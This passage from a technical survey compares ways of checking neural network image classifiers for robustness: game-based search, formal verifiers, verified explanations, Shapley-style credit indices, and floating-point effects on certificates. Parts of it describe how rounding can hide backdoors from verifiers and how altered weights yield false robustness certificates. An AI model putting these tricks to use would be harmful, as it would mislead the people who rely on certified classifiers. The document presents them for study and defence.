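SobolBox did badly on the sentence benchmark, which has 30 inputs. It reported 816 of the 1,080 cases as safe, and the organisers judged 403 of those answers wrong with the tolerance applied. It found counterexamples in only 215 of the 647 unsafe cases. A handwritten digit has 26 times as many inputs, so failing to find a counterexample by sampling, including by random play in the game, is weak evidence that a picture is safe.

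### Verifiers without tuning

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user would. The tests covered 79 networks from earlier research, 41 for digits and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images per network. The main analysis used an L∞ radius of 0.012.

This L∞ radius of 0.012 is the same number as the game's L2 lower bound, but it covers many more images. The L∞ ball contains the whole L2 ball of that radius, as well as images in which every pixel has changed by 0.012, which for a digit is an L2 distance of 0.336.

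For digit networks with ReLU neurons and no max-pooling layers, the three verifiers that run on graphics processors together decided 2,308 of 2,500 cases and reported 2,180 as safe. A few of those 2,180 may be wrong, because König counted a case as safe when verifiers disagreed and no counterexample was available. Many of the networks had received robust training, which makes proofs easier. Even so, verifiers have established a stronger lower bound for many digits than the game's 0.012, which is for one digit.

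Results were less even on other kinds of network. On networks with max-pooling layers, the same three verifiers decided only 128 of 400 digit cases. On networks with tanh activations, VeriNet, which runs on CPUs, decided 556 of 600 cases, while the two GPU tools that support tanh together decided 319. The game's upper-bound search runs unchanged on all these networks, so it can at least provide an attack when a verifier does not support a layer or runs out of time.

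### The same training, a different seed

Measurements on one network may not apply to another with the same design and training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 digits for every network, with a limit of five minutes per case. They then repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars.

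| Pictures | L∞ radius | Average share proved safe | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points across seeds, but the share proved safe differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

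The variation is less extreme when measured as a distance. The average share for digits falls by about 59 points as the radius grows from 0.006 to 0.008, or roughly 30 points per 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the typical provable radius, or around a seventh of that radius. This is a good reason to report radii, as the game and bisection are meant to do, instead of the share that passes at one chosen limit.

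Le and Cao also collected 11 papers, including the BRONet and LipNeXt papers, that report certified accuracy improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. They argue that differences between seeds could exceed these improvements. Their experiment does not show this, because they tested ordinary networks at radii where the share changes very quickly, while most of the 11 papers are about classifiers built or trained for certification. Still, nobody can judge the improvements properly without training the same classifiers with several seeds.

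Choosing the best seed does not reliably fix this either. When Le and Cao split the 100 pictures into halves, the networks' results on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher for digits but as low as 0.311 for Mars. Chance may partly explain the weaker correlation, because a share measured on 50 pictures can easily be off by 7 points, about as much as most of the Mars seeds differed.

### What complexity theory predicts

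Wu and colleagues prove that the time to solve their game exactly is polynomial in d/τ, the search limit divided by the grid spacing, but exponential in the number of input entries.

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check because, given the phase of every neuron, a single linear program can find the counterexample. The problem is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, and one benchmark in the 2025 competition uses this to turn a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with v inputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons. An input with the required outputs exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

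The largest formulas the benchmark allows have 100 variables and 500 clauses, which gives 700 neurons and up to 2⁷⁰⁰ combinations of phases. For a formula with 100 variables, a grid with only two points per input would have 2¹⁰⁰ points, or about 10³⁰. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA decided all 100 formulas correctly. This shows that the number of possible combinations is a poor guide to running time, but not that verifiers can handle the worst case, because random formulas of this size are also easy for ordinary logic solvers.

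Nor is the number of neurons the only thing that matters to a verifier. With n inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons, the number of phase combinations that can actually occur is at most

1 + N + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of N. With two inputs and 512 neurons, this comes to 131,329 instead of 2⁵¹². Few inputs therefore help verifiers as well as the game. With hundreds of inputs, both approaches are exponential in the worst case, though a verifier's bounds often let it skip most of the combinations.

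### A test that would decide the question

There appears to be no published comparison of the game's lower bounds with a verifier's on the same networks and images. DeepGame did not take part in the 2025 competition, and Wu and colleagues compared it with other programs only as an attack.

A fair test could train the published digit architecture with ten seeds and use the same 100 digits for each network. L∞ would be the best distance, since verifiers handle it well and the game's grid error is smallest there. The game and the verifier would get the same computing budget, and the game's would include the time needed to find Lipschitz constants. At fixed intervals, the testers would record the nearest error found and the largest radius within which every input, not just every grid point, is proved safe. They would also need two simple baselines to show whether the game's search adds anything: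 a standard attack and the radius found by dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constants.

The testers should vary the number of pixels that can change, from two to all 784, and separately vary the size of the network. They should also hide known errors in some networks to catch false proofs. The 2025 competition included 50 such cases, designed by the developers of α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN found all 50 errors, while NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the cases as safe and CORA wrongly reported 18.

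The game is most likely to outperform a verifier when only a few pixels can vary and the network is too large for the verifier to split into cases. It may have no advantage even then, because α,β-CROWN decided all 32 instances in the two-input benchmark, whose networks have up to 67 million weights.

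## Do feature scores tell more than proofs about features?

For each group of pixels, the competitive game measures the distance to the nearest misclassified image that differs only in that group. Computing a verified explanation instead starts with a limit ε and involves searching for a group of pixels that can provably all vary by up to ε at once without changing the label. Both methods concern an attacker who can change only part of the image, but the game requires the groups to be chosen in advance.

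### Which pixels have to stay fixed

The explanation is the set of pixels that have to stay fixed. A set E of input entries explains a label at limit ε if the classifier gives the same label to every input that agrees with the original on E and differs from it by at most ε elsewhere. The set of all entries always qualifies, so researchers look for sets that would no longer qualify if any entry were removed. Logicians had already studied such sets, without the limit ε, and called them "abductive explanations".

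*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds a limit on how far the input may change and pairs abductive explanations with contrastive ones, which are minimal sets of entries that allow the label to change when their values can vary. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one entry with every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds.

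The first toy classifier changes its label once x1 + 2·x2 reaches 1.3. At the input (0.1, 0.2), with an L∞ limit of 0.5 and inputs kept between 0 and 1, changing x1 alone can raise it to 0.6 and the sum to 1.0, so the label stays the same. Changing x2 alone can raise it to 0.7 and the sum to 1.5, which changes the label. Guaranteeing the label therefore requires fixing x2 but not x1, so x2 by itself is the only minimal explanation.

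The game's distances, 0.8 for x1 and 0.4 for x2, agree with this because 0.5 lies between them. The explanation leaves out x1, the entry that sets the game's score.

The two methods differ when both entries change together. At ε = 0.3, neither entry can change the label alone, but raising both brings the sum to 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4, which changes the label. Keeping the label therefore requires fixing either x1 or x2, so there are two explanations. The single-entry distances, 0.8 and 0.4, are not enough to show this without the L∞ safe radius for both entries together, which is 0.267.

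### Freeing one pixel at a time

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), co-written by Min Wu, who had earlier led the work on DeepGame, computes such explanations with a verifier. It starts with every pixel fixed and visits the pixels in a chosen order. At each pixel, the verifier checks whether the label can change when that pixel and all those already freed vary by up to ε. The pixel is freed if the verifier proves that the label cannot change, and stays fixed if it finds a counterexample.

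In the nine-pixel illustration, the program frees pixels 1, 2 and 3, fails on 4 and 5, frees 6 and 7, fails on 8 and frees 9, which leaves pixels 4, 5 and 8 as the explanation. One pass is enough because the set of free pixels only grows. An error that the attacker can reach with pixels 1 to 4 free is still reachable when more pixels are free, so trying to free pixel 4 again later would also fail. Each failure produces a misclassified picture that anyone can inspect.

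The researchers prove that the explanation is valid if the verifier is sound, and that no pixel in it can be released if the verifier is also complete. They call such an explanation "optimal", though checking the pixels in a different order might give a smaller one. An incomplete verifier leaves more pixels fixed. For handwritten digits with ε = 5%, explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels and took an average of 175 seconds with a complete verifier, compared with 331 pixels and 106 seconds with an incomplete one.

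VeriX first visits the pixels that least affect the predicted class's score. On digit images, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. About 603 other pixels on average could then vary together by 5%, or 13 brightness levels, without changing the prediction. In the game's terms, those pixels form one large feature with a proved L∞ radius of at least 0.05.

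For traffic signs, the explanations lay mostly inside the sign, which suggests that the network does not depend much on the surroundings. The competitive game was meant to answer this kind of question about what the network depends on. But ε was only 0.5%, little more than one brightness level, so the proof does not cover larger changes to the surroundings, such as a laughing emoji beside the sign.

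Wu, Wu and Barrett also compare VeriX with Anchors, which is faster but gives no guarantees and selects whole segments of a picture. They overlaid each of 100 digit explanations from Anchors on 1,000 other pictures, and only 37 of the explanations kept their label every time. They report 100% for VeriX, but that figure refers to changes within ε, a much milder test than replacing the background.

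### Faster explanations and time limits

Explaining the classification of a digit image takes 784 verifier calls, one per pixel. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes computing an explanation as about as hard as deciding robustness, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of features. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that saves calls by testing pixels in batches and halving a batch if the proof fails.

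The December 2025 paper *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* introduces FaVeX, which makes three further changes:

- It starts with batches, but switches to single pixels for good once a batch of one has failed, because long runs of harmless pixels are then rare.
- It reuses the verifier's case splits from the previous query, which usually differs by only one pixel.
- It looks for a counterexample near the closest miss of the previous search, changing only the newly added pixels.

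The table gives average seconds per picture. All three methods use the same underlying verifier. Each average covers 100 pictures for the small networks but only three for the large one.

| ReLU neurons | Pictures | ε | One by one | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 0.1 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 468 | 198 | 14 |
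| about 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 7,980 | 9,165 | 4,447 |
| about 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 6,533 |

On small networks, FaVeX is up to 34 times as fast as the one-by-one method, and most of the gain comes from the new counterexample search. On the large network, it is 1.8 times as fast for digits and barely faster for CIFAR-10. Reusing case splits hardly helps there.

The large network also needed a new definition of an explanation. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the ordinary procedure found no counterexamples, so every pixel in its explanations was included only because its query timed out. The procedure took about four hours per digit and seven per CIFAR-10 picture. Under the new definition, a pixel whose query times out joins an "unknown" group and keeps varying in later queries. More pixels then vary at once, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For digits,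 the average explanation had 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 unknown ones.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* ranks pixels with counterexamples as more important than unknown ones, but its nine-entry example undermines this ranking. In that example, entry 7 times out and entry 8 then yields a counterexample. Under the ordinary procedure, however, the verifier had proved that entry 8 can safely vary together with entries 1 to 5, the only others that were free. The counterexample must therefore change entry 7, which the ranking puts lower, and it may not need to change entry 8 at all.

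These explanations are also large, covering 58% of a digit and 72% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so they tell a reader little about what the network relies on. Their size depends heavily on the order in which the pixels are checked. On the 100-neuron traffic-sign network, with the same pictures and the same ε, VeriX's order left 852 pixels fixed and FaVeX's left 287. Both sets of proofs are correct, but someone who saw only the larger explanations would think the network needs about three times as much of the picture.

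### Sharing the credit

A decision can have several valid explanations. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets every condition, the approval has three explanations: age and purpose together, credit score, and balance. Someone who sees only the first cannot tell that the credit score would have been enough.

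Cooperative game theory can combine feature scores with proofs about features. The features are the players, and a set of features earns 1 if fixing it guarantees the label and 0 otherwise. A power index, a formula first developed to measure voters' influence, divides the credit among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the probability that it completes the guarantee when the features are fixed one at a time in random order. Its Banzhaf index is the share of sets of other features that guarantee the label only when the feature is added. The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain a feature, and the Deegan-Packel index splits one point equally among the features in each explanation.

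| Index | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Shapley | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The credit score is one, two, three or five times as important as age, depending on the index. Biradar and colleagues prove that the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices are each uniquely determined by a list of properties. But the two lists differ only in the total that the scores must add up to, so the theorems do not settle which index to use.

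In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) give an example that counts against the Holler-Packel index. Suppose feature 1 alone is an explanation, and features 2 to 5 appear in two explanations of five features each. Holler-Packel ranks features 2 to 5 above feature 1, although fixing feature 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues find that Shapley and Banzhaf have the most attractive properties. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) still reviews a range of indices and the principles each satisfies.

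SHAP, the best-known tool based on Shapley values, uses a different game. The value of a set of features is the model's average output when those features are fixed and the others vary at random. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a model with two yes-or-no features to show how SHAP can go wrong. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. At the input (1, 1), fixing the first feature fixes the output, yet that feature's exact SHAP score is 0 and the second feature's is 1/4. In the guarantee game, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0.

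SHAP measures average effects across all inputs, and the second feature does have one. But that effect occurs only where the first feature is 0, so it doesn't explain what keeps this output at 1. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that a designer can use such irrelevant regions to push the scores almost anywhere.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that in the guarantee game a feature scores 0 exactly when it appears in no minimal explanation. They also prove that replacing abductive explanations with contrastive ones leaves the Shapley values unchanged. This second result has an awkward consequence, which appears in the toy classifier when the game allows changes only up to ε.

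| L∞ limit ε | Minimal explanations | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.267 | Nothing needs fixing | 0 | 0 |
| 0.267 to just under 0.4 | x1 alone, or x2 alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 to just under 0.8 | x2 alone | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 or more | x1 and x2 together | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second and last rows have the same Shapley values, although fixing either entry is enough in the second row and both must be fixed in the last. The values also do not change steadily as ε grows. The value of x1 goes from 0 to 1/2, back to 0, and then to 1/2 again.

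Computing these scores takes far more work than finding one explanation. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that computing them is NP-hard even for some logic circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. An exact calculation for a 784-pixel image of a digit could involve 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels.

Sampling random orders in which to free the pixels would reduce the computation somewhat. A pixel's Shapley value is the probability that the guarantee first fails when that pixel is freed, and binary search can find the pixel where this happens in about ten verifier calls per order. But the average Shapley value is at most 1/784, so a useful estimate would take many thousands of orders. Grouping the pixels into ten features would leave only 1,024 sets to check, not many more than the 784 calls VeriX makes, but the scores would then depend on how the pixels are grouped, as the game's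 scores do.

### A distance or a yes

All four rows of the toy example's table follow from three distances: 0.267 for both entries together, 0.4 for x2 alone and 0.8 for x1 alone. This is the best argument for scores like the game's. The explanations at ε = 0.41 and ε = 0.79 are identical, and neither shows that x1 can change twice as far as x2 before the label changes.

Users of explanations must also choose ε, which Wu, Wu and Barrett acknowledge is difficult. For one handwritten "0", every pixel was free at ε = 1%, so the explanation was empty. As ε rose to 5%, 10% and 100%, more pixels had to stay fixed. Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it is still free, which in effect replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance.

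The game's distances have two weaknesses. They describe one feature at a time, so they miss the 0.267 in the toy example. Their precision also depends on the bounds, and in the ship run of Wu and colleagues the score could lie anywhere from 0.56 to 1.75. An explanation proves less about distance, but its proof covers hundreds of pixels varying together.

A verifier can also find the distances by bisection, varying one feature at a time while the rest of the picture stays fixed. At ten calls per feature, ten features would need about 100 calls, roughly an eighth of the number VeriX makes for one digit.

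Two features are enough to find out whether a network relies more on a road sign or on the trees behind it. Finding the distances for the sign, the surroundings and the whole picture by bisection would take about 30 calls. As in the toy example, those three distances would give the explanation at every ε.

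## What does a proof cover in practice?

A proof of robustness covers a mathematical function and a set of inputs around one image. The classifier in use is a program that rounds its numbers, and it may receive altered images outside that set. Either difference can mean that a correct proof does not apply in practice.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in single precision, 53 in double), so the gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers grow with their size. Just above 2,097,152 (2²¹), single-precision numbers are a quarter apart.

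The two-neuron network from earlier has the margin 0.1 + a − b, where a and b both equal relu(x), so in exact arithmetic the margin is always 0.1. At x = 2,097,152, however, adding 0.1 to a changes nothing, because the next number the program can store is 2,097,152.25. Subtracting b then leaves 0. If the program subtracts b from a first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A verifier that splits on the sign of x proves this network safe for every ε. In single precision, though, the two classes tie at every x from 2,097,152 upwards, so the label depends on how the program breaks ties. Pixel values never get that large, but values inside a network can, especially if someone chooses the weights to make them large.

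The order of addition can also vary. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of pictures processed together.

### The same network on another machine

Szász and colleagues used floating-point rounding to hide a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays inactive until something triggers it. They added neurons to a digit classifier that compute sums like 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in double precision if the program adds from left to right. When such a sum takes the trigger value, the network's accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

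Three versions of the backdoor react to the order of addition. The researchers ran them in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of one or ten pictures. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the first version labelled 0.11% of the digits correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. A fourth kind of backdoor reacts to the number of bits.

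They then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three set-ups, on 100 digits.

| Backdoor | Active in exact arithmetic? | Environments that triggered it | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, version 1 | Yes | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, version 2 | No | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, version 3 | No | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of bits | In one of the ten tests | Either 32-bit or 64-bit, by design | 10 of 10 |

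Much of the last column follows from the second. In version 1 the mathematical network itself misbehaves, so any verifier that gets the mathematics right will detect the problem. In versions 2 and 3 the mathematical network is harmless, so a proof of its robustness is true but doesn't apply to every program that implements the network. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN failed to detect version 2. DeepPoly, DeepZ and their two refinements detected it, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

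Failing to detect version 3 is a weaker criticism of a verifier, since none of the eight environments triggered that version. The researchers reply that a verifier should allow for every order, because it is very hard to list the orders a complex system might use.

In the bit-length test, nine set-ups worked in 64 bits and missed a backdoor that is active only in 32 bits. The tenth, β-CROWN in 32 bits, gave a plainly false proof, because it missed a backdoor that is active in 64 bits and, by the backdoor's design, in exact arithmetic too.

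Careful verifiers use interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval always contains the exact sum. It is also guaranteed to contain the program's sum if the verifier adds in the same order and with the same precision, but not if the order is unknown. Simple rules for choosing an order, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the worst case. The researchers conclude that verification should target the deployed program, but they do not offer a verifier that does this. They expect it to require strong assumptions about the program's environment, preferably a fixed order of operations.

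### Bugs in a certifier

Certificates can fail for reasons other than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program by Leino and colleagues that certifies predictions by comparing margins with Lipschitz constants. They found three flaws, each of which an attacker could exploit.

The most damaging flaw was in the power method, which the program used to estimate each layer's constant. To avoid dividing by zero when rescaling the vector, the program divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the length before rescaling is only 10⁻¹⁰, so the added term is ten times as large as the length itself. The program returned 9.43 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵, and the error can be much larger for smaller weights.

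To exploit this, the researchers trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the network computes the same scores as before. But the program now reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits were correctly classified and robust to L2 changes of up to 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified digits.

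The other flaws were simpler. The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, whatever the radius, even though an input that produces such an output lies on the decision boundary. It also computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with extremely small weights, because of rounding.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions and bounds each layer's constant from above. On a digit network trained to be certifiable, it certified 95.74% of the test pictures at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original program. But computing the constants was slow, taking 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each picture took about 8 milliseconds.

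### False certificates from a verified program

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true safe radius, which leaves some margin for rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the verified certifier and found that this margin is not always large enough.

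For three ordinary networks, the false certificates were harmless because they appeared at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any change of interest. A search among ordinary 8-bit pictures at the standard radii, such as 0.3 for digits, found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the networks as a malicious supplier might. For the digit network, he added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. Adding a constant doesn't affect a Lipschitz constant, so the certifier's calculation hardly changed. But single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removed the finer detail from the neurons' values. The altered network still labelled 98.33% of the digits correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found a picture within the radius that the running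 program labelled differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certificates issued there.

His remedy keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. A prediction is certified only if its margin exceeds the combined bound on the effects of perturbation and rounding. A refinement tightens the bound by also running the network once in double precision to measure the rounding error at the original image. The table gives the share of test images certified in single precision.

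| Pictures | L2 radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It certifies slightly fewer inputs on the first two sets and considerably fewer on CIFAR-10, mainly because the norms of the CIFAR-10 inputs are large relative to the radius. In double precision it loses no certified inputs on any of the networks, but in half precision it certifies nothing. Murray also cut the time needed to compute the CIFAR-10 constants from 19 hours to about 20 seconds by using ordinary floating-point arithmetic and tracking its errors. The machine-checked proof covers the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

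Few verifiers account for rounding in the network. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT all assume exact arithmetic. ERAN, which includes DeepPoly, accounts for rounding by adding an allowance to each multiplication, but these allowances build up from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10 in single precision, they reduced the share of images that were both classified correctly and proved robust from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's settings underestimated the rounding, which favoured ERAN.

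### Proofs that others can check

A modern verifier is too large to prove correct line by line. Tobler and colleagues borrow an idea from "certifying computation", in which a complicated program produces evidence for its answer and a small verified program checks that evidence. Counterexamples are already evidence of this kind, because anyone can check one by running the network on it.

A proof of robustness can also be checked without trusting the program that found it. For the two-neuron network, LipSDP's result rests on an algebraic identity that a reader can confirm by multiplying it out, even if the solver that found it has bugs. A branch-and-bound proof would need a record of every case and its bound, which could be very long. Checking that record would rule out mistakes in the search, but the proof would still apply only to the network computed in exact arithmetic, unless the bounds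 allowed for rounding in the program that runs it.

### Test cases with known answers

Another way to find faulty verifiers is to give them problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) does this to catch false proofs. Its 26 networks were trained to be wrong at 206 chosen points but right almost everywhere around them, so that standard attacks miss the errors. Any proof that a network is safe around one of these points is therefore false. The 50 hidden-error cases in the 2025 competition, where NeuralSAT and CORA gave false proofs, came from a version of this benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe.

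In May 2026, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, published the opposite kind of test, made up of cases that are known to be robust. One of their constructions starts with a layer based on

relu(α − x) + relu(x − β),

which is 0 for every x between α and β. Applied to each input entry, it maps the whole ball to a single point, so the rest of the network can be as large and tangled as the designer likes without affecting the answer. Another uses relu(s + b) − relu(s + c) with b greater than c. This difference is never negative, but a verifier that treats the two neurons separately cannot tell, which is the same difficulty as in the two-neuron network. None of the five verifiers tested proved more than 36 of the 46 cases of this second kind.

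Of the 225 cases, α,β-CROWN got 193 right, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105. Most of the remaining cases timed out or used layers the tool does not support. But several verifiers reported robust cases as unsafe, for instance when the radius was 0.999 times the exact safe radius. Troxell and colleagues attribute these errors mostly to numerical tolerances. Such false alarms waste effort but do not make an unsafe network look safe.

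A separate test with unsafe cases exposed a worse problem. A popular verifier reported unsafe cases as robust because it mishandled properties that contain an "or". Its developers have since fixed the bug.

The known answers are less certain than the paper's title suggests. For 22 cases with polynomial networks, the answer depends on a numerical search from 50 starting points that found no boundary point inside the ball. Another 31 depend on a radius from a mixed-integer solver, which also rounds. The other 172 have ordinary mathematical proofs.

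Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge when it lies very near the boundary. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a tiny tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that this tolerance changes the problem, because a safe ball may become unsafe when slightly enlarged. One tool could then prove safety while another produced an accepted counterexample, and both would count as correct.

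Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers run it on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the error condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run rounds too, so the verdict still depends on the software in the closest cases.

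### Does running the program protect the game?

Unlike a verifier, DeepGame runs the actual program at every grid point it visits, so any error it finds is a real error of that program on the machine used. Its upper bounds also include the effects of rounding.

The game's lower bounds do not carry over to a program that rounds. Between grid points they rely on a Lipschitz constant, and Murray points out that such a program is not a Lipschitz function, because its output can jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. His altered networks have the same Lipschitz constants as the original networks, so the game could verify the points on its grid and miss an error between them.

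The margin test can be repaired in the way Murray repairs his certificate. Suppose rounding moves each score by at most δ anywhere in the ball. The margin computed at a grid point may then be 2δ too high, and the program's margin at a nearby input may be 2δ lower than exact arithmetic would give. A grid point with margin g therefore passes only if

g > ½ · d(k, τ) · max over c of (ħ_A + ħ_c) + 4δ.

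For ordinary networks, δ is probably too small to matter at useful radii, but it can determine the result for a network designed to exploit rounding. Finding a valid δ and finding the Lipschitz constants both require the weights.

Running the program can cover every possible input when very few pixels can change. An ordinary image file allows 256 levels per entry, so if only two grey pixels can change, there are 65,536 possible pictures, and the program can classify them all. This needs no Lipschitz constant, and the results already include any rounding error, provided that the classifier later runs on the same kind of machine and adds in the same order. The number of pictures grows quickly, however, and reaches about 10¹² with five pixels.

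### A certificate for a wrong answer

Even if the program computes exactly what the proof assumes, the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues, who advocate built-in guarantees, acknowledge this. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the classifier is in use, and they write that no current method comes close.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. The operator of a classifier sees only the picture that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the altered picture lies well inside the region of the wrong class, it also gets a certificate, and its certified radius then measures the distance back towards a correct answer. They conclude that the operator cannot tell from a certificate alone whether an attack has taken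 place.

A certificate becomes informative once one knows how far an attacker can move the picture. Suppose a classifier receives a picture with a certified radius of 0.283. If an attacker moved it by 0.2, the original lies inside the certified ball, so it has the same label and the attack failed. An attack that changed the label must have moved the picture further than 0.283. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who stay within the certified distance, but they doubt that real attackers will do so.

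Correctness can also be measured in advance by computing certified accuracy on pictures with known labels. LipNeXt's 55.8% on CIFAR-10 means that no L2 attack of size 0.42 or less can reduce its accuracy on those test pictures below 55.8%. The result may not carry over to other pictures, and Cullen and colleagues reasonably complain that researchers rely on a few standard datasets with little variety.

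They also warn that certificates can help attackers. A published radius shows how far away the nearest error must be, so an attacker can skip everything closer. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. The risk mostly applies to services that return a radius with each answer but keep the network secret, because an attacker who has the weights can compute the radius anyway.

### Attackers who leave the ball

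An attacker isn't restricted to the norm used in a certificate. Cullen and colleagues show that a guarantee in one norm may cover little in another. With n input entries, an L2 radius of r covers L∞ changes only up to r/√n. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 entries, so changing each of them by one brightness level, which nobody would notice, is an L2 distance of 1.52. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of such pictures at a radius of 1, which doesn't cover that change. An L∞ certificate of 8/255 covers changes of up to eight levels in every entry at once, but not a change of nine levels in a single entry.

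Some harmless changes to an image are very large in every norm. Suppose a handwritten "1" is a white stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the side switches 40 pixels between black and white, an L2 distance of 6.3, but a person still reads a "1". The certified radius for digits in Murray's tests was 0.3. Cullen and colleagues give rotations and shifts as examples of changes that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover. They add that attackers may also plant backdoors during training or steal the model.

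The best argument from proponents of certification is that defences without guarantees are worse, and Brau and colleagues point out that such defences have repeatedly failed. A certificate permanently establishes that no change within one well-defined set will alter the classifier's decision. It also covers unintended disturbances, such as sensor noise, if they are small enough.

Cullen and colleagues concede that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that words like "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards, so that certificates become "security theater". They support this prediction with a comparison to privacy guarantees rather than with observations of people using certified classifiers. Their objection applies strongly to a supplier who advertises a certified classifier as secure, and much less to one who states the norm, the radius and the test set.

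### Which objections apply to every method

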